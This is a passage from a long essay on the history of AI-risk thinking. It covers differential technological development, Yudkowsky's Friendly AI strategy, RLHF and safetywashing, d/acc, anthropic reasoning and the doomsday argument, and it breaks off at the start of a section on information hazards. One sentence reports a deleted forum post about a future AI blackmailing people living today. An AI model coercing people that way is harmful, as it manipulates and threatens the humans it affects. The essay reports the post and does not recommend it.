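|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 18.3% |
| Defence arrives 5 years earlier | 5 years | 9.6% |
| Danger arrives 5 years later | 5 years | 9.6% |
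| Both arrive 5 years earlier | 10 years | 18.3% |
| Defence arrives 3 years earlier, danger 4 years earlier | 11 years | 19.9% |

Bringing the defence forward by five years nearly halves the risk, and delaying the danger by five years reduces it by the same amount. Bringing both forward by five years leaves the risk unchanged, because people spend just as long undefended. A research programme that speeds up the defence can still increase the risk if it brings the danger forward by more.

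The example assumes that every undefended year is equally dangerous and that the defence works completely once it arrives. The annual risk would more likely rise as the technology spread to more people. Shortening the gap would then be worth more than the table suggests, because it would remove the most dangerous years.

### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

Bostrom's most striking application of the idea was to superintelligence, which he wanted developed early, before nanotechnology. He accepted that superintelligence was dangerous but thought humanity would have to face that danger eventually. If it came first, it could advise on policy and speed up work on nanotechnology so much that the period between the first dangerous replicators and adequate defences would be short. He thought that getting nanotechnology first, on the other hand, would do little to make superintelligence safer.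 The main exception he allowed was that nanotechnology might need to come first if it is important to reach superintelligence by uploading human minds rather than by building AI, because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.

Some invented numbers illustrate the argument. Suppose superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe whenever it arrives, and nanotechnology carries a 10% risk unless a superintelligence already exists to manage it. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 20%. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, so the total risk is 28%.

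The weak point is the assumption that the risk from superintelligence stays at 20%. If researchers used the extra time to reduce it below about 11%, it would be safer for nanotechnology to come first. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom still preferred superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, but he recognised that it could be better for both to arrive later, because people would have longer to work out how to control a superintelligence.

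Nielsen questions another step, since a superintelligence that helped attackers more than defenders would worsen the danger from nanotechnology. He suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as differential technological development, and wonders whether the label simply reflects public worry, which in 2002 was more about nanotechnology than AI. He nonetheless finds it increasingly plausible that people will need superintelligence to develop adequate protection.

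### Selective support

The policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI* makes the same argument about which technology to develop first. Yudkowsky judged that safe AI would reduce the danger from nanotechnology more than safe nanotechnology would reduce the danger from AI, and concluded that Friendly AI was "the best challenge to confront first". A Sysop would remove the other dangers altogether. Even without one, a Friendly AI of roughly human ability could work enthusiastically on defences against nanotechnology and refuse to design weapons.

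Yudkowsky had another reason for haste, which is not in section 9.4. As computers get faster, people need less ingenuity to build an AI, but they need just as much to make it friendly. With enough computing power, crude methods such as simulated evolution would work as well as careful design, but he thought they made friendliness harder to achieve. Eventually someone might create an AI by accident. So he wanted Friendly AI to appear soon after computers first became powerful enough for any AI.

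He then marked each of three policies with a plus or a minus. He gave regulation a minus because he expected lawmakers to choose whatever rules sounded plausible, such as unbreakable commands in the style of Isaac Asimov's robot stories, which he considered unworkable. He also thought courts could not check what mattered most, such as whether the programmers had avoided fooling themselves.

Relinquishment, Bill Joy's proposal to give up certain technologies, also got a minus. Yudkowsky objected to Joy's use of "we" because humanity was not united enough to make such a decision. He would not believe in a worldwide halt to progress in computing until he saw the world give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. He thought a partial ban would leave AI to the countries and factions least likely to care about friendliness, while computers kept improving.

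"Selective support", which meant choosing the technology one likes and trying to accelerate it, received the plus. Its supporters could do some good without first winning political power. Yudkowsky described this as essentially the institute's own strategy. The institute had started a Friendly AI project, was urging other projects to take friendliness seriously, and was spreading its theory as widely as it could.

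Selective support is half of Bostrom's proposal, since it speeds up the good technology without slowing the bad one. Yudkowsky left out the other half deliberately because he thought that attempts to slow AI would backfire. But the protective technology he wanted to accelerate was itself an AI, and would become the danger if its builders got its goals wrong, a problem that vaccine researchers mostly do not have. He expected even a project in a great hurry to spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on the rest of the AI as on making it friendly. By that estimate, more than nine-tenths of the work on a Friendly AI would be work on AI in general.

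### Who had the idea first

In a LessWrong history of AI risk, Muehlhauser listed selective support among the problems that *Creating Friendly AI* tackled, and added that Bostrom "would later call" it differential technological development. The dates give some support to this order, but they are very close together.

Yudkowsky announced the draft on 18 April 2001, two days before the start of the Foresight gathering at which Bostrom gave his talk. The table of contents in the announcement already marks regulation and relinquishment with minus signs and selective support with a plus. It lists the policy chapter at 34 kilobytes, about its length in the finished version, so most of the argument was probably in place. Yudkowsky must have revised the chapter afterwards, though, because the finished version quotes Bostrom's paper. On 30 April, when Yudkowsky argued on the Extropians list that Friendly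 AI should come before nanotechnology, he was still asking Bostrom whether that paper was out.

Bostrom's side is harder to date. When he told the list on 12 May that the paper was ready to read, he included an abstract that mentions "several implications for policy and ethics" without naming them. An undated Foresight Institute notice, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, reproduces his description of the paper as a "beefed-up version" of the talk, with particular attention to destructive uses of nanotechnology. Neither text shows whether the May version contained section 9.4. In a footnote to the published paper, Bostrom says he wrote a passage on defence budgets in section 9.5 before the attacks of 11 September 2001. At least part of his policy discussion therefore predates the attacks, and the neighbouring section 9.4 may well do so too.

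Bostrom had certainly seen Yudkowsky's draft by the time he published, because he cites it in the paper. He does not cite it in section 9.4, where he introduces differential technological development. He uses the words "I want to call" there, claiming the name more clearly than the idea.

Both men could have got the idea from Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology and co-founded the Foresight Institute. His 1980s book *Engines of Creation* follows a chapter called "Engines of Destruction" with one called "Strategies and Survival". Drexler doubted that anyone could reliably suppress nanotechnology and argued for building defences, which he called active shields. Bostrom's paper cites the book for active shields and for the difficulty of regulating a technology that needs no rare ingredients or large industrial plants.

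Bostrom had known this line of thought for years. In an essay he began in 1997, he described Drexler's practice of designing machines that nobody could yet build, so that people could foresee dangers and prepare countermeasures "in good time". Yudkowsky had read Drexler too. *Creating Friendly AI* refers to *Engines of Creation* on another subject, and Drexler praised Yudkowsky's book when it appeared.

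Yudkowsky's version probably circulated first, by days or weeks. If Muehlhauser's wording implies that Bostrom merely renamed Yudkowsky's idea, it goes beyond this order of events. It seems more likely that both men adapted Drexler's thinking about nanotechnology to AI. Bostrom contributed a name that suits any technology, and he kept open the option of slowing development, which Yudkowsky had rejected.

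### Differential intellectual progress

Muehlhauser and Salamon broadened Bostrom's idea in a 2012 book chapter, "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". They called their version "differential intellectual progress" and defined it as prioritizing intellectual progress that reduces risk over progress that increases it. For AI, this meant that work on safety should outpace work on capability, so that the first superhuman AI would be safe.

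The wider term suited the institute because much of what it wanted to advance was not technology. Deciding what goals a superintelligence should have, for example, is partly a philosophical problem. The new term also reflected a change in the institute's aims. In 2001 Yudkowsky had mainly wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology, but in 2012 Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted knowledge about safe AI to arrive before AI itself. That is harder to arrange because the same researchers, using the same methods, often produce both knowledge about safety and knowledge about how to build AI.

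Some people on LessWrong took the idea further. One contributor asked whether preventing human-level AI for the foreseeable future would make more sense than trying to make it friendly. He thought a delay of ten thousand years would be well justified if people used the time to make social or other advances that cut the risk of catastrophe by even 1%. Bostrom had estimated that a one-point reduction in risk justifies a delay of ten million years, which is a thousand times longer. In section 9.4, however, Bostrom had used the same concern for the long-term future to argue for getting superintelligence early.

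### Research the institute did not publish

Marcello Herreshoff, Nick Hay and Peter de Blanc each spent time between 2005 and 2007 helping Yudkowsky with technical problems he thought a Friendly AI would have to solve. They tried to design systems resembling AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no real computer could run exactly. They also worked on a decision theory for agents that reason about themselves, and on the limits Löb's theorem places on such reasoning. According to the theorem, a formal system of the usual kind can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. This makes it difficult for an AI that rewrites itself to trust the proofs of a successor that reasons in the same way.

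Almost none of this work was published. Muehlhauser explained that this was partly because the institute did not want to speed up general AI without making matching progress on safety, though he was describing events from before he ran it. There may also have been more ordinary reasons. The group was very small, its members were under little pressure to publish, and some of the work may not have been finished. Secrecy also meant that outsiders deciding whether to donate could not tell whether the group was holding back important results or had none.

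This restraint was a departure for the institute, which in 2001 had published *Creating Friendly AI* and a long text on how to build a seed AI. Withholding research that might help others build AI matches the half of Bostrom's proposal that selective support had left out, so of the institute's changes in practice, this may be the most likely to have come from his idea. But Muehlhauser does not credit Bostrom with it, and Yudkowsky had decided in late 2002 that he did not know how to build such a machine safely, which was reason enough not to help anyone else build one.

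The institute later made some of these subjects public. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff published a paper on the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. MIRI moved back towards secrecy in 2018, when it made nondisclosure its default.

### Research that helps both sides

Differential progress is hardest to achieve when the same research advances both safety and capability. A well-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate an AI's answers and developers train it to produce answers that people rate highly. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, helped develop the method as a step towards AI that does what people want. It also made chatbots much more useful, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, whose success in late 2022 brought a lot of investment to AI.

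Christiano defended this work in 2023. He thought that it had only modestly affected the pace of AI, since companies would have adopted something similar before long. He also thought that without it, people would have taken longer to recognize what AI systems could do, and progress might then have come more suddenly. His reasoning is plausible, but it depends on a guess about what companies would otherwise have done. In the terms of the worked example, the method helped only if it brought safety forward by more than it brought the danger forward.

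Another difficulty is that developers can present gains in general capability as progress on safety. "Safetywashing", a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, compared the scores of dozens of AI models on safety benchmarks with the models' general capabilities, and found that the two were closely correlated for many of the benchmarks. A developer could therefore raise such a score just by making a more capable model. The paper recommended concentrating on safety goals that researchers can separate from general capability.

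Bostrom had voiced a related concern years earlier, according to notes on a conversation with him published by Open Philanthropy (2015). He thought it more useful for AI researchers to learn the existing work on safety and develop new ideas from it than to relabel their long-standing research. He also worried about speeding up some fields, including parts of bioengineering.

### Which technologies are protective?

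To apply the idea, people have to know which technologies reduce risk. Nielsen gives five examples to show how uncertain this can be.

| Technology | How it might protect | How it might endanger |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack | Deters other countries from using nuclear weapons | Lets one country devastate another |
| Missile shield | Stops incoming missiles | Makes a first strike more tempting for a country that no longer fears retaliation |
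| Brain–computer interfaces | Might help people keep up with AI | Might let companies or governments influence or dominate users |
| Vaccines | Prevent disease | Could protect an attacker who spreads the disease |
| Geoengineering | Might limit climate change | Might disrupt the Indian monsoon and the food supply that depends on it |

Nielsen thinks vaccines clearly reduce risk on balance, but he finds that well-informed people often disagree about whether a technology is defensive or offensive, even though each side considers the answer obvious. Bostrom recommended surveillance in 2002 because it would make regulations easier to enforce, on the condition that citizens could also watch the people watching them. Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk unless it is designed very differently.

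These disagreements matter because funders already use the idea to decide what to support, and a wrong classification could lead them to fund dangerous technologies. Nielsen suggests reviewing each judgement regularly, getting independent evaluations, and perhaps using prediction markets. Ćirković has proposed a map of possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, that would show in advance where the dangerous ones lie. Such a map would be useful, but drawing it would require knowing a good deal about inventions that do not exist yet.

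Progress in one technology also tends to speed progress in others. In his 1997 essay, Bostrom thought it plausible that superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology would each quickly lead to the other. If so, changing their order might gain only a little time. In *Superintelligence*, he warned that research on uploading minds might first produce AI that used some of the brain's methods without faithfully copying anyone's mind.

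These problems are less serious for technologies that are already in use or nearly ready. Nielsen names fire-resistant building materials and better aircraft safety as clear successes. But Bostrom meant the idea to guide choices about distant technologies, where such judgements are much less reliable.

### Faster progress in general

In his 2014 essay "On Progress and Prosperity", Christiano argued against the common belief that the best way to help future generations is to speed up science and the economy as a whole. He agreed that progress had greatly improved people's lives, but he thought that speeding up everything together would mostly bring the same future sooner, with little effect on how the very long run turns out. To affect the very long run, people have to change how fast some things improve relative to others.

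His argument resembles the row of the table in which the danger and the defence both arrive five years earlier. Faster progress could also mean that all research goes twice as fast. The ten-year gap would then shrink to five years, and a risk of 2% per calendar year would add up to about 10% instead of 18%. Whether speed helps therefore depends on what causes the danger. In *Superintelligence* Bostrom distinguished "state risks", which build up for as long as people remain in a vulnerable situation, from "step risks", which come from making a particular transition. An asteroid strike is a state risk, so reaching an effective defence sooner reduces it. Creating superintelligence is mainly a step risk, and hurrying leaves less time to prepare for it.

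In a 2013 essay, "Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project", Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, suggested as a rule of thumb that faster technological progress may do more harm than good, while progress in the social sciences is probably beneficial. He wanted the world to become more peaceful, democratic and thoughtful before it acquired tools that could do permanent damage. He called the project positive-sum because people with very different values would all gain from a slower race to build AI. His main concern was suffering rather than extinction, so a person can accept differential progress without accepting Bostrom's argument about astronomical waste.

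Tomasik allowed for many exceptions to his rule, and it needs them. Better social science could help a dictator control a population, and some new technology, such as a vaccine, is beneficial. The rule is more useful as a warning against assuming that all progress is good than as a way to choose between particular projects.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed the best-known recent version of the idea in his November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". He called it "d/acc" and offered it as an alternative to effective accelerationism, a movement to advance technology as fast as possible. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. Buterin wanted faster progress on protection against physical attack, disease, hacking and misinformation.

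Buterin added a condition that Bostrom had not imposed in 2002: protective technologies should not concentrate power. This condition counts against mass surveillance, and even more against the single superintelligent guardian that Yudkowsky had once hoped for. It also limits the approach, since a decentralised defence may be too weak against a technology that lets one small group kill everyone.

Buterin seems to have taken this worry seriously. In "d/acc: one year later" (January 2025), he considered what to do if superintelligence arrived before the defences were ready. He suggested making people legally liable for the harm their AI systems cause. If stronger measures proved necessary, he favoured having a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. This would slow the dangerous technology directly, as Bostrom's temporary limits on assemblers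 were meant to do.

Other recent work applies the idea within AI. In "AI Tools for Existential Security" (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that people can bring forward particular uses of AI, such as tools for forecasting, negotiation and safety research. Even a small speed-up could matter greatly if it put a protective use ahead of a dangerous one. "Asymmetry by Design", published the same year by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposed giving network defenders better access to AI hacking skills than attackers have. This policy would change who gets to use a capability first, and the capability may already exist.

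Supporters of a pause in AI development often make their case in similar terms. In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding describes the main motive as giving safety and governance work time to catch up with capabilities. He adds that the value of campaigning for a pause depends partly on what else campaigners could do with their time. A pause helps much less if safety research stops too, because the gap is then no smaller when work resumes. The brief pause in Bostrom's 2026 paper on timing would come just before full deployment, when safety researchers could study the finished system.

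## Anthropic reasoning

Arguments about which technology should come first depend on estimates of risk. People usually estimate the risk of an event by counting how often it has happened. This method fails for disasters that kill everyone, because nobody survives to count them. Bostrom studied this kind of problem in his doctoral thesis, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (Bostrom 2000). LessWrong later discussed the subject enthusiastically, but it is less clear that the institute ever based a decision on it.

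### Observation selection effects

Bostrom (2002) introduced the subject in *Anthropic Bias* with an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. If fish shorter than six inches can slip through a net, catching a hundred longer fish is no evidence that the pond has no shorter ones. In an observation selection effect, the evidence is limited because someone has to exist to observe it.

The evolution of intelligent life on Earth, for example, does not show that intelligence evolves easily on similar planets. However rarely it evolves, everyone who asks how easily it does so lives on a planet where it evolved, or descends from those who lived on one. Bostrom noted that even a telepathic survey of every alien civilisation would not help, because all of them would report that intelligence had evolved on their planet too. Our existence is evidence against the view that intelligence is rare only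 if, on that view, it probably wouldn't have evolved anywhere.

### The two assumptions

Bostrom's starting point for correcting such biases was the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which people should reason as if they were a random sample of all the observers who actually exist, past, present and future, within a suitable "reference class". In his simplest example, a hundred prisoners are in separate cells, 90 of them blue on the outside and ten red. A prisoner who knows only this should be 90% confident of being in a blue cell, since 90 of the prisoners would win if they all bet on blue.

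The philosopher John Leslie had extended this reasoning to people who live at different times. In his example, three people receive an emerald in one century, and 5,000 others receive one several centuries later. Someone who has an emerald but doesn't know which century it is should bet on the later one, since that bet wins for 5,000 people and loses for three.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) applies when the number of observers is uncertain. It treats a person's existence as evidence for hypotheses that imply more observers, in proportion to their number. Bostrom illustrated the difference with a machine that tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the machine creates one man with a black beard. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates two men, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. Each man wakes in the dark, knows the set-up, and later sees the colour of his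 beard.

| Rule | Chance of heads, in the dark | Chance of heads, after seeing a black beard |
|---|---|---|
| SSA without SIA | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| SSA with SIA | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Under SSA alone, a black beard is evidence for tails, because a man created after tails was certain to have one, while a man created after heads had a 50% chance. Under SIA, heads starts out more probable than tails, which exactly offsets this evidence.

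### The doomsday argument

The same calculation, applied to the human race, gives the doomsday argument. The physicist Brandon Carter thought of it first but did not publish it, and Leslie was the first to set it out clearly in print, in 1989. Bostrom compared the hypothesis that 200 billion humans will ever live with the hypothesis that 200 trillion will. He estimated that about 60 billion people had been born, so a person alive in 2002 had a birth rank of roughly 60 billion.

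Under SSA, the chance of having any particular birth rank is 1 in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and 1 in 200 trillion on the second. The birth rank therefore favours the smaller total by

(1 ÷ 200 billion) ÷ (1 ÷ 200 trillion) = 1,000 to 1.

Someone who began by thinking the two totals equally likely should now be 99.9% confident of the smaller one. In Bostrom's own example, the smaller total started with a probability of only 5%, and the argument raised it to about 98%. According to the argument, people should expect fewer future humans than their other evidence suggests, but it gives no date for humanity's end. Someone who began with enough confidence in a long future can keep some of it.

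In 1993, the astrophysicist Richard Gott published a cruder version that skips the starting probabilities. He reasoned that we probably don't live in the first or last 2.5% of all human births, and inferred with 95% confidence that between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion people are still to come. Bostrom objected that this ignores everything else people know. For example, if we learned that terrorists planned to blow up Stonehenge tonight, we wouldn't use its age to predict how long it will last.

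SIA cancels the doomsday argument. A total of 200 trillion people means 1,000 times as many observers as a total of 200 billion, so a person's existence favours the larger total by 1,000 to 1. The person's birth rank then favours the smaller total by the same factor, which restores the original probabilities. Other writers had used this reply in the 1990s, but some people still reject it. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) argues that the cancellation fails once one allows for how observers are distributed through space, and puts the risk of global catastrophe above 0.2% a year. At that rate, the risk over a century would be about 18%.

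### Bostrom's reservations

Bostrom rejected both the doomsday argument and SIA, the assumption that would cancel it. He illustrated his objection to SIA with a thought experiment about a "presumptuous philosopher". Physicists have narrowed the possible theories of the universe to two, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. Before they can run a simple experiment to decide between them, the philosopher uses SIA to announce that the theory with more observers is about a trillion times more likely to be true. Bostrom found this absurd. SIA also implies that anyone who thinks there is any chance that the universe contains infinitely many observers should be certain that it does. A LessWrong commenter concluded from this instead that people should be more careful with infinity.

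Bostrom resisted the doomsday argument by questioning the reference class. Rocks do not belong in it, since nobody could wonder whether he was a rock, but the boundary is hard to draw among creatures that think. The argument works only if people in the distant future belong to the same class as a person reasoning today. Bostrom thought their beliefs, concerns and perhaps the physical make-up of their minds might be so different that nobody today had to include them. He replaced observers with "observer-moments", short stretches of an observer's life, and allowed the reference class to vary from one moment to another.

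Bostrom expected the choice of class to remain partly subjective, which is a drawback of this escape. He answered that a scientific use of anthropic reasoning should give the same result for any reasonable class. The doomsday argument fails this test, and he judged it "non-compelling", especially in its more ambitious versions. He thought it was a stronger argument against there being vast numbers of future people very like us than against humanity surviving in some form.

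### Survival as evidence of safety

In "Existential Risks", Bostrom warned against inferring from life's long survival on Earth that life is hard to destroy. Even if disasters sterilise most similar planets before intelligence evolves, anyone who asks the question will live on one of the exceptions. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, gave this warning a mathematical form. Suppose a huge volcanic eruption has a probability P of happening in a given period, and our ancestors would survive it with probability Q. Among the survivors, the probability of having an eruption in the past is

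PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ).

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this comes to about 9%. Survivors who estimated the risk from their own past would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so the paper concluded that history gives no grounds for confidence about events certain to kill everyone.

The "shadow" is the set of disasters too large and too recent for anyone to find in their own past. No geologist could discover that a 100-kilometre asteroid hit Earth in the last million years, however common such asteroids are. The bias matters most for hazards that people assess mainly from Earth's own record, and less for asteroids, which astronomers can look for directly. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), which used an earlier version of the model, mentions the Toba eruption about 74,000 years ago as a possible near miss that, on one speculative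 hypothesis, left only around 1,000 people alive.

A LessWrong post titled *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster* soon linked to the paper. One forum member, who preferred SIA and did not worry about the doomsday argument, thought people could accept the anthropic shadow whichever rule they used.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argued that people should not accept it at all. Survivors do tend to see fewer disasters than the true rate would suggest, but their survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and the two effects cancel. The calculation is short. The probability of surviving n periods with k eruptions is proportional to

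Pᵏ × (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ.

The last factor is the same for every value of P, so it cancels when someone who knows Q compares possible values of P. This leaves the ordinary formula for estimating a coin's bias from k heads in n tosses. With a long enough record, the observed frequency is a good estimate of the true one.

The general formula in *Anthropic Shadow* has the same form, but the two papers disagree about whether people may treat their own survival as something they have learned. Thomas returned to the fishing net to illustrate this. A net's wide holes are evidence that a pond has no small fish if someone designed the net to catch every fish in that pond, but they give no information about small fish if someone picked the net without knowing the pond.

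Thomas's answer seems right for a single planet whose inhabitants might never have existed. It is less secure if the universe is so large that intelligent observers will appear somewhere even if disasters are common, and if they appear only after billions of years without a fatal disaster. All observers then find that their past was free of fatal disasters, whether disasters are common or rare. Under SSA alone, that past does not help them tell which is true, and the anthropic shadow remains. Under SIA it does help, because a safer universe contains more observers. The dispute is therefore partly the old one between SSA and SIA, and the forum member was too quick to think the choice between them did not matter.

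Bostrom had already helped find a way round the problem for disasters that come from space. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), he and the physicist Max Tegmark proposed using the date when Earth formed. If cosmic disasters often sterilised planets, most observers would live early in the history of the universe, before a disaster reached them. Because Earth formed fairly late, they inferred with 99.9% confidence that such disasters strike no more than about once in a billion years. The method does not apply to dangers that people create, which were the Singularity Institute's concern.

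### The Great Filter and the simulation argument

The apparent absence of aliens may also be evidence about our future. In the 1990s Hanson argued that at least one step between lifeless matter and a civilisation that spreads through space must be extremely improbable, since we see no such civilisations. He called this obstacle the Great Filter. We may have been lucky enough to pass it already, perhaps at the origin of life, but if it lies ahead, nearly every civilisation at our stage fails. Bostrom wrote in his 2008 essay "Where Are They?" that he hoped explorers would find no life on Mars, because life that had begun independently on two neighbouring planets would suggest that the early steps are easy, making it more likely that the filter lies ahead of us.

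Katja Grace, a blogger who later worked at MIRI, combined the filter with anthropic reasoning in her 2010 thesis, "Anthropic Reasoning in the Great Filter". She argued that SIA, which counters the original doomsday argument, leads to another one. Suppose that a million planets have simple life and that only one of them will produce a civilisation that settles space. About one planet reaches our stage if the filter comes early, and about a million do if it comes late. SIA therefore favours a late filter by up to a million to one.

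The conclusion depends on there being a filter strong enough to need explaining. In "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and FHI's Toby Ord argued that scientists are so uncertain about the origin of life and intelligence that the absence of detected alien civilizations should not surprise anyone. On their account, this absence is weak evidence of danger ahead.

Bostrom's simulation argument also starts from what observers like us should expect. If advanced civilisations ran large numbers of detailed simulations of their ancestors, most minds like ours would be simulated. So either almost no civilisations reach that stage, or almost none of those that reach it run many such simulations, or we are almost certainly living in one. Bostrom thought the argument needed only fairly uncontroversial assumptions about observation selection, and because of it he listed the shutdown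 of a simulation among the existential risks.

### What human evolution says about AI

Anthropic reasoning came closest to the Singularity Institute's own subject in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom 2012). Several writers, including the philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec, had argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers could probably do so before long. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that this argument ignores a selection effect. Even if evolution produces human-level intelligence on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, a large enough universe would still contain intelligent observers, and they would find that evolution had succeeded on their planet.

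The objection has little force under SIA, because if intelligence evolves easily, there are far more observers, so our existence is strong evidence that it does. Shulman and Bostrom noted that some people would object to settling a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. Under the main alternatives to SIA, people have to search the evolutionary record for evidence undistorted by the selection effect.

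One such piece of evidence is the intelligence of animals only distantly related to us. In slides on MIRI's website, Shulman observed that octopuses, crows and elephants all seem to have evolved fairly high intelligence from a common ancestor something like a flatworm. We could ask how easily intelligence evolves even if these animals did not exist, so observation selection explains their intelligence less easily than ours. He saw three possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves easily once there are nervous systems, the last step from a crow or a chimpanzee to a human is very hard, or the common ancestor had an unusually promising kind of brain.

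Carter had suggested timing as another clue. If intelligence requires several very improbable steps, then on the rare planets where they all happen, they tend to be spread fairly evenly over the planet's habitable period. With n such steps, the time left after the last one averages 1/(n + 1) of that period. If Earth is habitable for about 5.5 billion years and humans appeared with one billion left, the best fit is four or five steps. In 2025 the geobiologist Daniel Mills and colleagues questioned this model in *Science Advances*. They suggested that major steps in evolution may have become possible only after the environment changed, for example once there was enough oxygen, and then required little luck. If so, the timing gives little reason to think that intelligence is improbable.

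Shulman and Bostrom concluded that evolution should still make people somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible, because the evidence rules out many ways intelligence might have been hard to evolve. They were more cautious about building AI by rerunning evolution on computers. They estimated that a year-long run would need between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, when the fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10¹⁶. They thought engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but could not say whether this would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

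### From belief to action on LessWrong

The forum's main contribution was to ask what a person should do in these puzzles instead of what they should believe. Yudkowsky showed why this might matter in "Outlawing Anthropics", a LessWrong post of September 2009. A coin toss decides where 20 copies of one person wake up. After heads, 18 wake in green rooms and two in red rooms. After tails, the numbers are reversed. The experimenter then asks the copies in green rooms, who all reason alike, to accept or refuse a deal for the whole group. The deal pays $1 to everyone in a green room and takes $3 from everyone in a red room.

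The deal gains the group $12 after heads (18 − 6) and loses it $52 after tails (2 − 54). Before the toss, its expected value is

(0.5 × 12) − (0.5 × 52) = −$20,

so the person should plan to refuse. A copy who wakes in a green room is now 90% confident of heads, and calculates

(0.9 × 12) − (0.1 × 52) = +$5.60.

Under the usual rules, the copies accept the deal, even though they share the values of the person who planned to refuse it and have learned only what that person expected some of them to learn. Yudkowsky wondered whether the right response was to forbid anthropic updating altogether. In another post that month, "The Anthropic Trilemma", he asked, without claiming to have the answer, whether someone could expect to experience winning a lottery by arranging for a trillion copies of himself to exist briefly if he won.

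Wei Dai, a forum member and computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, had offered a possible solution a few weeks earlier in "Towards a New Decision Theory". In his approach, which became known as updateless decision theory, an agent does not revise its probabilities when it finds out where it is. It uses its original probabilities to choose the best overall plan for all the situations it might be in. In Yudkowsky's example, that plan is to refuse, so the copies in the green rooms refuse. Dai later named the doomsday argument and the presumptuous philosopher among the problems that had led him to the theory. He had been discussing such questions online since the late 1990s, and Bostrom thanked him in the acknowledgements of *Anthropic Bias*.

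At FHI, Armstrong developed a related approach in "Anthropic Decision Theory" (2011). He set aside the question of which anthropic probabilities are correct. To make a decision, an agent needs only ordinary probabilities, such as a coin's chance of landing heads, a view about which other agents will decide as it does, and a set of values. The approach can be applied to Bostrom's machine, which creates two men if a coin lands heads and one if it lands tails. Suppose that each man, before learning how the coin landed, can buy a ticket that pays £1 if it landed heads.

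If the men want to maximise their total winnings, a ticket at price x gains 2 × (1 − x) after heads and loses x after tails, so it is worth buying below 67p. If they want to maximise their average winnings, the loss is the same but the gain is only 1 − x, so the ticket is worth buying only below 50p. Someone betting alone would buy below 67p under SIA and below 50p under SSA. Men who agree about every fact can therefore bet differently because they value different things.

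The same reasoning applies to the doomsday argument. A pound won by one person raises the average wealth of all humans 1,000 times as much if there are 200 billion of them as it does if there are 200 trillion. Someone who cares about the average should therefore bet as if the argument were sound, while someone who cares about the total should ignore it. This explains why the puzzle was so hard to settle by arguing about evidence. Armstrong's theory covers how to bet but deliberately leaves open how likely humanity is to survive, so it will not satisfy people who want an answer to that question.

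### Whether the institute's plans depended on it

The Singularity Institute supported research on the subject. A LessWrong post with the same main title as Shulman and Bostrom's paper, *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, described Shulman as a research fellow of the institute and recommended the paper to anyone interested in the institute's recent work. Shulman and Bostrom also referred readers to the thesis of Grace, who was part of the LessWrong circle, for a helpful review of the rival approaches.

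Plans that relied on the research are much harder to find. Neither Yudkowsky's early reasons for haste nor his explanation of his later caution required a choice between SSA and SIA. The paper on evolution could have affected how soon the institute expected AI, but it appeared 12 years after the institute began working on the assumption that AI was feasible. Bostrom's 25% estimate of existential risk drew partly on anthropic arguments, but it was his own judgement, not the institute's.

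The Great Filter offers a clearer test because it is a reason to focus on risks other than AI, the institute's main worry. A hostile superintelligence that wiped out its makers would probably use the resources of space, and astronomers might see the results. As Grace pointed out in 2010, it would therefore not explain why we see no sign of alien civilizations. Anyone persuaded by her argument for a late filter should have become more worried, relative to AI, about disasters that leave nothing behind, such as nuclear war or a plague, but the institute continued to work on AI.

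The Singularity Institute's researchers had a more practical use for these puzzles because a computer program can have many identical copies and may have no way to determine which copy it is. The designers of a Friendly AI would have to decide how it should act in that position. Yudkowsky had worked on decision theory with colleagues before LessWrong opened, and the forum's discussions later led to a workshop and a mailing list on the subject. Dai's theory became part of that work, and the institute kept decision theory on its research agenda after changing its name to MIRI.

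## Information hazards

LessWrong's interest in decision theory also led to its most notorious attempt at secrecy. In July 2010 Yudkowsky deleted a post about how a future AI might blackmail people living today, and banned further discussion of it. Many people now call such material an "infohazard", short for Bostrom's term "information hazard". Bostrom had put a draft of his paper on the subject online in 2009. The Singularity Institute had kept research private even before that draft appeared, including most of its technical work from 2005 to 2007.

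### Bostrom's definition

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when people spread, or might spread, true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Bostrom left out false information because many of the ways it does harm are obvious, as when someone wrongly believes that a drug is safe. Harm from true information is easier to overlook because most people assume that more knowledge is better.

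Bostrom first sorted the hazards by how the information travels.

| Type | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
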